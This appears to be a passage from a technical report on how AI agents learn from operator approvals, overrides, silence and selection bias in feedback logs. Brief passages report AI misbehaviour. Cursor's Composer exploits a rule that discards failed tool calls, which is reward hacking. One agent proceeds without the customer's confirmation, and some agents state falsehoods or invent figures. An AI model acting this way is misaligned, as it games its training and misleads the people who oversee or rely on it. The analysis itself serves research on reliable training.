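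The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is the mathematical constant, turns any number into a probability. The symbol $\kappa$ (kappa) is the operator's capability in a particular domain at a particular time, from 0 to 1. The constant $b_0>0$ is the weight of an operator with no capability, and $b_1>0$ sets how much weight capability adds. A larger $\beta(\kappa)$ means the operator's choices follow the difference in value more closely.

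Neither the values nor the capabilities are known at the start, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. Hold the value estimates fixed and see how well they predict each operator's responses. An operator whose responses they predict well gets a high capability, and one whose responses they predict badly gets a low one.
2. Hold the capabilities fixed and re-estimate the values, with each response weighted by $\beta(\kappa)$.
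3. Repeat both steps until the estimates settle.

A simplified vote shows how much weight the remedy needs. Suppose that 70% of clinicians have a capability of 0.2 and override the drug, while 30% have a capability of 0.9 and accept it. The recommendation wins if

$$0.3\,(b_0+0.9\,b_1) > 0.7\,(b_0+0.2\,b_1),$$

which requires $b_1 > 3.1\,b_0$.

| $b_1$ as a multiple of $b_0$ | One expert's weight, in novices | Weighted vote for the drug |
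|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 40% |
| 3.1 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 54% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 59% |
| No limit | 4.5 | 66% |

Giving experts some extra weight is not enough, since setting $b_1 = b_0$ would still suppress the drug. An expert can never count for more than 4.5 novices in this example, so no choice of $b_1$ preserves the recommendation once novices make up more than about 82% of the clinicians. The threshold for $b_1$ also depends on the training objective. Singh and colleagues multiply each record's contribution by $\beta(\kappa)$. If $\beta(\kappa)$ also stays inside the logistic function, it counts twice, and the threshold falls to about $0.9\,b_0$. Singh and colleagues do not recommend values for $b_0$ or $b_1$.

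More seriously, the preference model cannot reproduce the case it is meant to solve. Since $\beta(\kappa)$ is always positive, an operator with low capability chooses almost at random but never picks the worse action more than half the time. Yet in Singh and colleagues' illustration, 80% of early-career nurse practitioners override a correct recommendation. The model treats this bias, a consistent preference for the easier option, as noise. A more accurate model would add a term for how difficult or risky each action seems to the operator, and make that term smaller for more capable operators.

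Singh and colleagues present a framework but do not report testing it. The framework came from work on a single live platform, and in April 2026 they wrote that validation of specific predictions was under way. The override rates in their examples are illustrative.

### The circularity of capability estimates

The method estimates operators' capabilities from their agreement with the value estimates, and it derives the value estimates from the operators it rates as capable. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override the drug and 15 accept it. If all of them start with equal weight, the first value estimates favour referral. These estimates match the 35 overrides, so the method rates those clinicians as capable and the 15 who accepted as incapable. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 and $b_1 = 5b_0$, the weighted vote for referral rises from 70% to 87%. If the method had started with the capabilities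 reversed, the drug would have received 54% of the weighted vote, so the same responses are consistent with either answer.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, studied this ambiguity in a related model, where trust in an expert can be negative. Reversing every value and every trust score at once leaves the probability of all the data unchanged, so no amount of data can show which version is right. They then trained the model on simulated experts, starting with equal trust in each expert and no ranking of the options. The model found the correct ranking in all 200 runs when three experts were reliable and one systematically preferred the worse option, but never when one was reliable and three preferred the worse option. Its ranking followed the majority, which is wrong in the heart-failure example.

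Singh and colleagues' method has two advantages over that simulation. It estimates capability across a whole domain, so clinicians who avoid one drug may reveal their inexperience in other decisions. This helps only if those decisions are hard enough to separate experts from novices. The method would also start from outside information, taking its first recommendations from medical guidelines and its initial capability estimates from credentials, training and years of experience. But it would weight all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks, when the majority could pull the value estimates in the wrong direction.

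Agreement is a doubtful measure of capability in any case. If the value estimates favour the software's own recommendations, a clinician who accepts every recommendation would match the estimates perfectly and be rated highly. A specialist with unusual patients may override often because of facts missing from the record, and would be rated as incapable. Singh and colleagues recognise the first problem and suggest watching for clinicians whose responses hardly vary.

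Their main reply to the circularity objection is to check the finished model against patients' outcomes. If the actions it rates highest are associated with worse outcomes, the developer rejects the model and starts again with stronger assumptions about who is capable. This check uses evidence from outside the loop, although linking an outcome to a single decision is itself difficult.

Tests on other kinds of data suggest that capability can sometimes be learned without such a check. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimated the reliability of 4,091 online workers who had judged which of two people in photographs was older. Weighting workers by reliability raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions. The benefit was much larger when the researchers added simulated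 spammers, though these were never a majority, making up at most 44% of all workers.

It is less clear whether two possible responses are enough to estimate capability. *REALM* (2026), a method that learns each annotator's expertise while training a language model, ranked annotators correctly in all its tests. But on a task with only two options, it estimated a reliable annotator's expertise at 0.28 when the true value was 0.9. A log of approvals and overrides also has only two options, unless it records what the operator did instead.

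### When experts share an error

Even with perfect capability estimates, the method assumes that capable operators are right. Singh and colleagues warn that experts may share a mistaken habit from their training, region or workplace. Weighting then strengthens the mistake, an effect they call *amplification bias*. If the earlier vote is reversed, the 30% with high capability wrongly override a new treatment and the 70% with low capability accept it. An equal vote keeps the treatment, but any $b_1$ above $3.1\,b_0$ removes it, and these are the same weights that kept the heart-failure drug. A developer cannot tell from the responses alone which situation applies. Singh and colleagues recommend comparison with guidelines, other sites and outcomes, and say that their method does not prevent this failure.

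In a study of ear diagnoses, experienced doctors were wrong in most of the cases where they overrode an AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors diagnose 100 images, first alone and three months later with AI recommendations. The AI was right about the main diagnosis in 95% of the images. In 499 cases, a doctor's first diagnosis had differed from the AI's. Doctors were right in 95.9% of the cases where they then adopted the AI's diagnosis, but in only 31.7% of those where they rejected it.

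| Doctors | Correct without AI | Correct after rejecting the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 8 of 48 |

The junior residents' rejections were the least reliable, so experience did matter. But the professors' rejections were no better than the senior residents', even though the professors were more accurate when working alone. The numbers are small, and the doctors saw only still images, each for up to a minute, so they had none of the private information that can justify an override in a clinic. The results are still a reason to be cautious about weighting operators by job title.

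### Corrections and bare rejections

A rejection alone doesn't show which action the operator wanted. Suppose an incident has ten possible repairs, all equally likely to be right, and the operator knows which one is. If the operator rejects one repair, nine candidates remain, so the rejection provides $\log_2(10/9) \approx 0.15$ bits of information. If the operator carries out the right repair instead, only one candidate remains, which provides $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, about 22 times as much.

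Singh and colleagues distinguish a rejection from a modification, in which the operator keeps the general idea and changes part of it. When a doctor replaces a 10 mg dose with 5 mg, the log shows that the doctor preferred 5 mg, that the recommendation was nearly right, and that the better dose was lower. A rejection also provides a complete comparison if the software links it to what the doctor later does for the same patient. Linking them requires no extra work from the doctor, whereas Singh and colleagues consider even ten seconds of form-filling per recommendation too much in a busy clinic.

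Some experimental evidence supports collecting more than an operator's verdict on an action. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared agents that learned from everything experts did, including direct edits to files and plans, with agents that learned only from the experts' messages. The first group scored higher, with 84.9 against 81.9 on writing tasks and 75.6 against 68.0 on data visualisation. The comparison does not separate the effect of the edits from that of other actions, such as inline comments.

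Reviewers can also correct an agent's work before approving it. In 28 of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, reviewers had made changes themselves before merging. If a log records only the merge, the reviewer's corrections look like the agent's work.

A correction may be only a partial improvement. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* compared simulated users who fixed everything they disliked in a summary with users who fixed only some of it. It measured how much editing the model's summaries still needed, relative to their length. Before training, this figure was about 0.95. Training the model to imitate the thorough edits lowered it to 0.54, but imitating the partial edits lowered it only to 0.93. Training on comparisons between the partial edits and the originals lowered it to 0.83. With the thorough edits, the same comparison method raised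 it to 1.08, which is worse than no training.

A correction can have the same causes as any other override. When the nurse practitioner refers a heart-failure patient to a cardiologist instead of prescribing the drug, the correction provides a complete comparison, with referral ranked above the drug. If the developer trains on that comparison as a judgment about the treatment, the model learns the wrong ranking, even though the example is very clear.

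## What silence and indirect reactions say

Most of an agent's actions get neither an approval nor an override. The operator moves on to another request, closes the window or never looks at the result. All of these count as silence, as does any later message that does not judge the action. A developer has to decide what to do with these records, and leaving them out of training also has consequences.

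### Why operators stay silent

Silence has at least five causes, and they have different implications for the action. The server examples are invented.

| Cause | Server example | What it implies | Record that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The operator reads the agent's report and turns to other work | The operator would approve | The operator opened the report and left the repair in place |
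| Inattention | The report sits unread in a busy channel | Nothing about the action | Nobody opened the report |
| Abandonment | The operator gives up on the agent and repairs the server by hand | The operator would reject | A manual change to the same service soon afterwards |
| Error not yet noticed | A restart hides a memory leak, and the errors return after four days | The operator would approve today and object on the fourth day | The later outcome |
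| No chance to respond | The agent restarts the service at night and notifies nobody | Nothing about the action | No report reached an operator |

Satisfied and frustrated users can look identical in a log. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users from recorded coding sessions by listing what each person wanted from the agent. A simulated user drops a request when the agent has satisfied it, when new information makes it unnecessary, or when the agent makes no progress and the user gives up. Any of these can end a session without another message. Even this method has to treat some silence as approval, because it infers what people wanted partly from results they "implicitly accepted".

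Unnoticed errors are common when the agent sees more than the user does, and users who see only the answer have little reason to object. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined online services that return an empty result without an error message when an agent searches with a term the service does not recognise. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with an empty result. Agents tried another term in 11 of those and never recovered the missing data. Most of their answers were cautious, but 28% of the silent failures led to an unhedged false statement that nothing existed, and 12% led to an invented figure.

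An agent can also learn to carry on without an answer. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), researchers trained a customer-service agent with simulated users who always stated everything it needed. The trained agent went ahead even when the customer's confirmation got lost. The reward depended only on the final state of the shop's database, so skipping the confirmation did not lower it.

### Missing not at random

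Let $j$ be the verdict an operator would give after examining an action, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and let $s=1$ if the operator stays silent. Statisticians call the verdicts *missing not at random* if the chance of silence depends on the verdict itself, even among cases with the same recorded context $x$ and action $a$:

$$P(s=1 \mid x,a,j=1) \neq P(s=1 \mid x,a,j=0).$$

If operators' silence varies only with the time of day, for example because they respond less often at night, and the log records the time, the verdicts are *missing at random*. Night-time repairs that get a response are then representative of those that don't, so a developer can correct for the missing verdicts by giving the night-time responses more weight. This correction fails if operators complain about bad repairs and say nothing about good ones, because the repairs that get a response are then worse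 than average at every hour.

Silence can still be evidence that an action was right, but its strength depends on how often operators look. Suppose operators object to 60% of the wrong actions they look at and praise 5% of the right ones. If they look at every action, they are silent about 95% of right actions and 40% of wrong ones, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, in favour of the action being right, which is moderately good evidence. If they look at only half of the actions, the ratio falls to 1.4. If they look at one in ten, it falls to 1.06, and silence is almost no evidence at all.

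A developer who does not know why operators were silent can code silence as approval, as neutral or as missing. In the next example, also invented, the agent performs each of three kinds of repair 1,000 times, and operators may react afterwards. The neutral coding scores an approval as +1, silence as 0 and an override as −1.

| Repair | Approvals | Overrides | Silences | Approval rate, silence as approval | Average score, silence as neutral | Approval rate, silence as missing |
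|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 20 | 10 | 970 | **99%** | 0.01 | 67% |
| Restart | 90 | 20 | 890 | 98% | 0.07 | **82%** |
| Root-cause fix | 300 | 200 | 500 | 80% | **0.10** | 60% |

Each way of coding silence ranks a different repair first. The training sets also differ in size, since dropping the silent cases leaves 640 of the 3,000 records. The log does not show which coding is closest to the truth. The patch's true approval rate is 2% if every silent operator would have rejected it and 99% if every one would have approved it. The same range is 9% to 98% for the restart and 30% to 80% for the fix. Because these ranges overlap, the ranking cannot be determined from the log without an assumption about silence.

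*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* tries to estimate the missing verdicts. It assumes that users copy a chatbot's answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act on it. Users who do not copy fall into three groups: those who like the answer but are not inclined to copy, those who dislike it and would have copied a better one, and those who dislike it and would not have copied anything. If $p$ is the probability that a user likes the answer and $t$ the probability that the user is inclined to copy, the probability that an uncopied answer was liked is

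$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

With $p=0.8$, the probability that an uncopied answer is good is 78% for casual conversation, which people rarely copy ($t=0.1$), but 29% for factual answers, which people usually copy ($t=0.9$). The method trains one model to estimate $p$ and another to estimate $t$, and uses both to decide how strongly to treat each uncopied answer as a good example.

The log shows only how often users copy, which is the product $pt$. A copy rate of 9% fits an answer that 90% of users like and 10% are inclined to copy equally as well as one that 10% like and 90% are inclined to copy. The probability that an uncopied answer was liked is 89% in the first case and 1% in the second. Only assumptions about the form of the two models can separate these cases. The paper's proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated group probabilities are already correct. Its experiments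 used datasets with known ratings and hid some of those ratings by a simulated rule, so they do not test whether real users' silence follows the model.

### Training on mostly neutral reactions

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) includes a study of user feedback that shows how much of a real log is silence in this sense. The data came from senior software engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. The team divided 125,528 task records into 535,737 rounds, each containing one user message and the assistant's complete response. A language model, Qwen-Plus, judged from the user's next message how the user had received each response. It labelled 76.6% of rounds neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, excluding rounds in which users first described their task.

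These percentages depend partly on the labelling model's instructions. The team told it to choose neutral whenever the signal was ambiguous, because it is "better to miss than to mislabel". The model was highly confident in 81.8% of its negative labels but in only 18.7% of its neutral ones. Users were probably satisfied in many of the neutral rounds, since the team observes that they usually go straight to their next requirement when the assistant has done well.

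The simplest way to use the labels is to train the model to imitate every response, with a weight of 1.2 for positive labels, 1.0 for neutral and 0.8 for negative. Neutral responses are therefore imitated with nearly as much weight as praised ones. If all rounds were equally long, neutral ones would supply 79% of the total weight, negative ones 17% and positive ones 4%, so the model would learn about four times as much from responses that users rejected as from those they praised.

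Lowering the negative weight further made the model worse. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks from the SWE-bench family, which test whether a model can repair real software.

| Weight of negative rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1.0 (plain imitation) | 41.8% |

The team's explanation is that rejected responses still contain a good deal of useful work. This is plausible, since a response with one mistake may include many correct steps. But it does not explain why a weight of 0.5 did worse than discarding the negative rounds, so the exact pattern may be partly noise. The scores do show that treating an override as a rejection of everything in a long response works poorly.

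Weights can reduce how much a model imitates a bad response, but cannot teach the model to avoid it. The team's second method, Span-KTO, can. It groups consecutive text with the same label into a span. For each positive or negative span $k$, it measures how much more probable the text has become under the model in training than under the starting model. This number, $u_k$, is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Training then minimises

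$$-\lambda_+\,\sigma\big(\beta(u_k-\bar u)\big) \text{ for positive spans,} \qquad -\lambda_-\,\sigma\big(-\beta(u_k-\bar u)\big) \text{ for negative spans,}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\bar u$ is a running average of $u_k$ over recent spans, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ weight the two kinds of span. The model lowers this loss by making praised text more probable than average and rejected text less probable. Neutral text stays outside the comparison, but the model still imitates it in the ordinary way.

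The benchmark gains mentioned earlier came from Span-KTO, which outscored both plain imitation and weighting on all five tests. It scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation, and 28.1% on Aone-bench, an internal test, compared with 14.8%. Three of the five benchmarks are the public SWE-bench sets, although the paper's introduction calls all five internal. Plain imitation used the same text without the labels, so the labels must have contributed to the gains. But the gains do not show that Qwen-Plus interpreted the users' reactions correctly in each round, or that imitating the neutral 76.6% was the best way to use them.

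### Pushback and retained code

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages. In sessions with Claude Code, users objected after the agent had finished in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The body of the paper reports these figures separately, while the abstract combines them (50.2%) and says that users push back in 50% of turns.

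This is more than twice the share of negative rounds in the Qwen Team's data. The users and agents differ, and so do the labelling rules. Baumann and colleagues also used a language model to label messages, and told it to lean towards pushback when a message contained words such as "undo", "wrong" or "you missed". They also counted changes of requirements as pushback, though users may change requirements even when the agent has done nothing wrong. A developer who applied both sets of rules to the same log would probably find quite different amounts of silence.

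In 79 of 100 cases, the labelling model agreed with human experts on whether a message was pushback. The true pushback rate would be near 25% if all the model's mistakes were false alarms, and near 67% if they were all missed objections. Two people labelling the same kind of messages agreed 94% of the time, so most of this uncertainty comes from the model.

How much of an agent's code users keep is a separate signal from what they write, but it can also change with the mix of projects and agents in the data. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits (the versions they saved to the project), up from 44.3% in the April version of the dataset. This rise is weak evidence that agents improved, because the number of projects more than tripled between the two versions and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

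Users kept 65.0% of the code in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, and 55.9% where the user and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the difference could reflect better-targeted code or less scrutiny, the same ambiguity as in a rising approval rate. Users who deleted only faulty lines, for example, would keep 65% of the code if 35% of it was faulty and they found every fault, but also if 70% was faulty and they found half.

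A security scan gives some support to the scrutiny explanation. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 detected vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits with shared authorship. However, the two groups of commits may come from different kinds of software, and users pushed back about equally often in both. Still, people can object to how a program behaves without reading its code, so pushback does not rule out careless review.

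The failures that matter most may be missing from the SWE-chat dataset. When a developer throws away everything the agent wrote, no commit follows and the session never enters the dataset. These sessions are missing because they failed, so the data are missing not at random. The recorded sessions have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions deserving a score of zero made up 10% of all sessions, the true average would be 65.9, and if they made up 30%, it would be 51.2.

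Subtler reactions are also hard to interpret. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) trained a model to predict which chatbot answers people preferred from how they moved the mouse while reading. It found that behaviour varied widely between people and depended strongly on answer length, partly because readers have to scroll through long answers. A developer who treated more mouse movement as a sign of more interest would therefore reward long answers.

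A user's reaction also depends on what the agent did. Kim and colleagues observe that if a user complains that an agent committed code too early, the complaint does not apply to a new agent that waits. Similarly, a user who accepted one agent's small change without comment might have objected to another agent's larger one, so a developer cannot simply reuse the user's silence as data about the new agent.

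### Methods that assign a meaning to silence

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, trained a small robot car under a supervisor who could take the wheel. The method treats the car's own driving before a takeover as "good enough", except for the last few steps, which it treats as bad. It uses the supervisor's driving after the takeover as an example to imitate.

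The method learns a cost $Q(x,a)$ for each action in each situation. This cost must be below a threshold $B$ for driving that was good enough and above $B$ for the steps just before a takeover. During a takeover, the supervisor's action must have a lower cost than the alternatives. In the experiments, the final 15 steps before a takeover, about three metres of driving, counted as bad.

Learning from the supervisor's silence made the steering smoother, because Expert Intervention Learning could also learn from smooth driving that gave the supervisor no reason to take over. A comparison method that learned only from the takeovers avoided collisions after 223 steps of expert control, compared with 311 for Expert Intervention Learning. But its steering was still 60% jerkier after the same number of training rounds, because most of its examples were sudden recoveries.

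This interpretation assumes that the supervisor takes over exactly when the car leaves the acceptable region. In simulation, a supervisor who intervened too rarely gave the car too little to learn from. A supervisor who gave similar situations very different scores limited how well the car could perform, because the method labelled some bad situations as good.

The assumption that operators take over soon after a mistake is much less safe when an agent's mistakes take time to appear. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes to a server, the twentieth is wrong, and the operator notices and takes over after the last one. With a window of 15 steps, the method labels the mistake good enough and the last 15 changes bad, though all 15 may be correct. A longer window would catch more mistakes that are noticed late, but it would also mislabel more good work. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended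 just after the agent had finished a plan. Even 15 steps may be too many there, since the user may have objected only to the plan.

*Leveraging User-Triggered Supervision in Contextual Bandits* (Agarwal, Gentile and Marinov, 2023) studies software that suggests the next word as someone types. A user who dislikes the suggestion usually types the word they wanted, which is a complete correction. But users decide when to correct a suggestion, so the corrected cases are not representative.

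Their method assumes that a user who makes no correction has received something almost as good as their own choice. Let $a^*$ be the action the user would have chosen and $d(a,a^*)$ its distance from the agent's action $a$, from 0 for equivalent actions to 1 for completely different ones. The assumption is that after silence

$$d(a,a^*) \le \nu,$$

where $\nu$ (nu) is a small number. The method can then score any other action $b$ by its distance from $a$. If distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third action is never shorter than the direct route, this score is wrong by at most $\nu$. With $\nu=0.05$, an action at a distance of 0.30 from the accepted suggestion is between 0.25 and 0.35 from what the user wanted.

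The assumption fails when the operator is away. Suppose the agent restarts a server, the operator would have wanted a root-cause fix, and the distance between the two is 0.8. Since the operator says nothing, the method gives the restart a distance of 0, as if it were exactly what the operator wanted, and the fix a distance of 0.8. More silence of this kind would reinforce the error.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe a way to learn without relying on silence. The software occasionally withholds its suggestion, so the user has to type the word unaided. If it chooses these occasions at random, the words are a fair sample of what users want in general. Learning is slower with this method. Over $T$ decisions, the total shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, whereas it would grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ if silence reliably meant that the suggestion was good.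 For a million decisions, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000.

Withholding one word delays a typist by a second. The equivalent for a server agent would be to ask operators to do some randomly chosen repairs themselves, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous. Agarwal and colleagues also combine the two approaches, using silence in all cases and correcting it with the random ones. But their method requires knowing $\nu$ in advance, and they leave open how to protect it when the assumption about silence is false.

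### Noisy feedback or poor judges?

Even when users say what was wrong, researchers disagree about whether the comments help to train a model. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such comments in two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They used a stronger model to write two replacements for answers that users had criticised, one from the original request alone and one from the request and the criticism. A reward model, which scores answers, gave the second the higher score in only 19% of comparisons on LMSYS. When the researchers added the criticism to the reward model's input, the figure was 48%.

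They then trained smaller models on the replacements and used GPT-4 to grade the results. For Mistral-7B trained on WildChat, using the criticism raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 5.8 to 6.3. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, it lowered the score from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench's requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

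In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the judges. They planted errors in good answers, such as removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user, not just the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer with or without feedback that explained the error. They did the same with answers that real users had criticised, and had another model check whether each revision dealt with the problem.

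| Answers | Revising model | Problem solved without feedback | Problem solved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real criticism | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real criticism | Small | 26% | 53% |

Next, they took the cases where only the revision with feedback solved the problem and asked a strong model to judge which revision was better. With real criticism, the judge chose the revision that solved the problem in 34% of cases for the large reviser and 54% for the small one. The remaining cases include ties, so the judge did not always prefer the worse revision in them, but it often failed to recognise a real improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models judge less accurately on problems they cannot fix themselves, and that judges tend to favour changes of style over changes of content.

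This is a serious objection to the pairwise comparisons in Liu and colleagues' study, and perhaps to GPT-4's grades as well. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and trained no model, so it doesn't settle whether the feedback is good for training. Their evidence is also weaker for real users than for planted errors. Agreement between human annotators and the model that decided whether a problem was solved had a kappa of 0.24 on real criticism and 0.81 on planted errors, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also kept only the 47.9% of real criticisms that a model considered relevant to every user with the same question, which would exclude, for example, a request for a vegan version of a recipe.

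The Qwen Team's results favour the view that feedback can be useful for training, since SWE-bench checks repairs by running tests and doesn't rely on a model to choose between answers. But the users in that study were senior engineers commenting on their own work, whereas many people in the LMSYS conversations were trying out chatbots. The two studies of chat feedback could both be right if anonymous chat contains some useful criticism and much that doesn't apply to other users. A direct test would train models on the same chat logs with and without the criticism, and score them on tasks with checkable answers.

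Better judges would not fix every problem with this feedback. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a chatbot for complying with a harmful request that it should have refused. Labelling this praise as positive would be accurate, but training on it would still teach the chatbot to comply.

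## Selection bias: which cases receive feedback at all

Silence is only one reason why an action ends up without a score. The agent may never have proposed the action, or a setting may have let it run without a prompt. *Selection bias* is the error that arises when the cases with a score differ systematically from those without one. Let $y$ be what a developer wants to measure, such as whether an action did damage, and let $o=1$ if the data contain a score for the action and $o=0$ if they don't. The bias is the average in scored cases minus the average in all cases:

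$$b = E[y \mid o=1]-E[y] = (1-\rho)\big(E[y \mid o=1]-E[y \mid o=0]\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the share of cases with a score. The bias is zero if every case has a score, or if the scored and unscored cases have the same average. Losing 90% of the records at random therefore adds noise but no bias, while losing 10% can do great harm if those records are the failures.

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands, of which 600 are Python programs. If 2% of the Python programs and 0.5% of the other commands cause damage, the overall rate is 1.4%. If the operator has allowed the agent to run Python without asking, the operator reviews only the other 400 commands. An operator who recognises all damage in those commands would still measure a rate of only 0.5%. The bias is 0.6 × (0.5 − 2) = −0.9 percentage points, so the true rate is almost three times the measured one.

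An action gets a score only if the agent proposes it, the permission rules send it to an operator, the operator examines it, and the data pipeline keeps the record.

### Actions the agent does not propose

A web page that a search engine never lists can't get clicks, however good it is. Zhuang, Qiao and Zuccon (2022), in *Reinforcement Online Learning to Rank with Unbiased Reward Shaping*, distinguish this selection bias, which the search engine causes, from position bias, which arises because users pay less attention to lower results. Extra weight can make up for rare clicks, but it can't help a page that has no chance of being seen, because there are no clicks to weight.

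Some products are built to hold back proposals that users would probably reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trained Tab, its code-completion model. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion has an expected reward of

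$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, assuming equal traffic. Users mostly lost suggestions they would have rejected, which is a real benefit when each one interrupts their typing.

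The same rule is riskier for larger decisions. In the invented server incidents, operators approve 98% of quick patches and 70% of root-cause fixes. With a threshold of 75%, the expected reward is 0.23 for a patch and −0.05 for a fix. The agent would therefore propose nothing rather than propose the fix, even though the fix solves more incidents.

A user's earlier responses can also affect which later suggestions get feedback. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 inputs, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%.

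### Permission rules and experienced users

Permission settings remove many of the remaining actions from review. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Most of these rules were broad, with about 5% of users allowing every shell command and another 43% allowing any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

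These choices depend on the person and the work, so the remaining prompts are not a random sample. They come more often from new or cautious users, and from kinds of command the user has not yet allowed. This could raise or lower measured quality. A narrow rule allowing a harmless command leaves a riskier set of actions for review, while a broad rule allowing Python may exempt the most dangerous ones from review.

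Auto mode, the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026, again changes which actions users review. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the session returns to manual approval. Many of the remaining approval prompts therefore follow a block, so their approval rate would not be comparable with the 97% from manual review, even if users judged actions the same way.

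Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Anthropic interprets this increase, together with the rise in interruptions noted earlier, as a move from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary as users gain experience.

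Developers collect fewer approvals and more overrides from experienced users. In a session where the agent approves its own actions, interruptions may be the only explicit responses. Approvals could make up 97% of a new user's explicit responses and 0% of an experienced user's, even if both were equally happy with the agent.

The study itself has some selection bias, because people who gave up on Claude Code never reached 750 sessions. Anthropic also notes that the product starts with manual approval, so part of the trend may come from people changing a setting they never wanted. It adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

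### Examined actions and discarded records

People do not always review the actions sent to them. On Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Approving each step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, so the most complex tasks get the least feedback per action.

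This imbalance need not distort an average much. If agents got 95% of actions right on simple tasks and 75% on complex ones, and the two kinds were equally common, the true average would be 85%, compared with 86.3% among actions with human involvement. The error would be larger if people mainly examined the steps they could easily understand within the complex tasks.

Better agents also receive less feedback. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

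Finally, developers themselves discard some records for legal, technical or statistical reasons. For example, Anthropic compared harm under manual approval and auto mode using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Firms with sensitive systems may be less likely to agree, and their agents may face different risks. Singh and colleagues deliberately exclude workflow overrides. They also lose outcomes when patients change insurer or get care elsewhere, and their records are less likely to capture slow decline at home than a hospital admission or a death.

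An agent can also learn to exploit a rule for discarding records. Composer did this when Cursor's pipeline discarded failed tool calls.

### Outcomes that depend on permission

A developer who measures outcomes and ignores operators' responses still has a selection problem, because a blocked action has no outcome to measure. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge released the defendant, so all the known outcomes come from defendants a judge considered safe enough to release. A model trained on these outcomes estimates $P(y \mid x, \text{released})$, the probability that a released defendant with characteristics $x$ fails to return, but the court needs $P(y \mid x)$ for all defendants.

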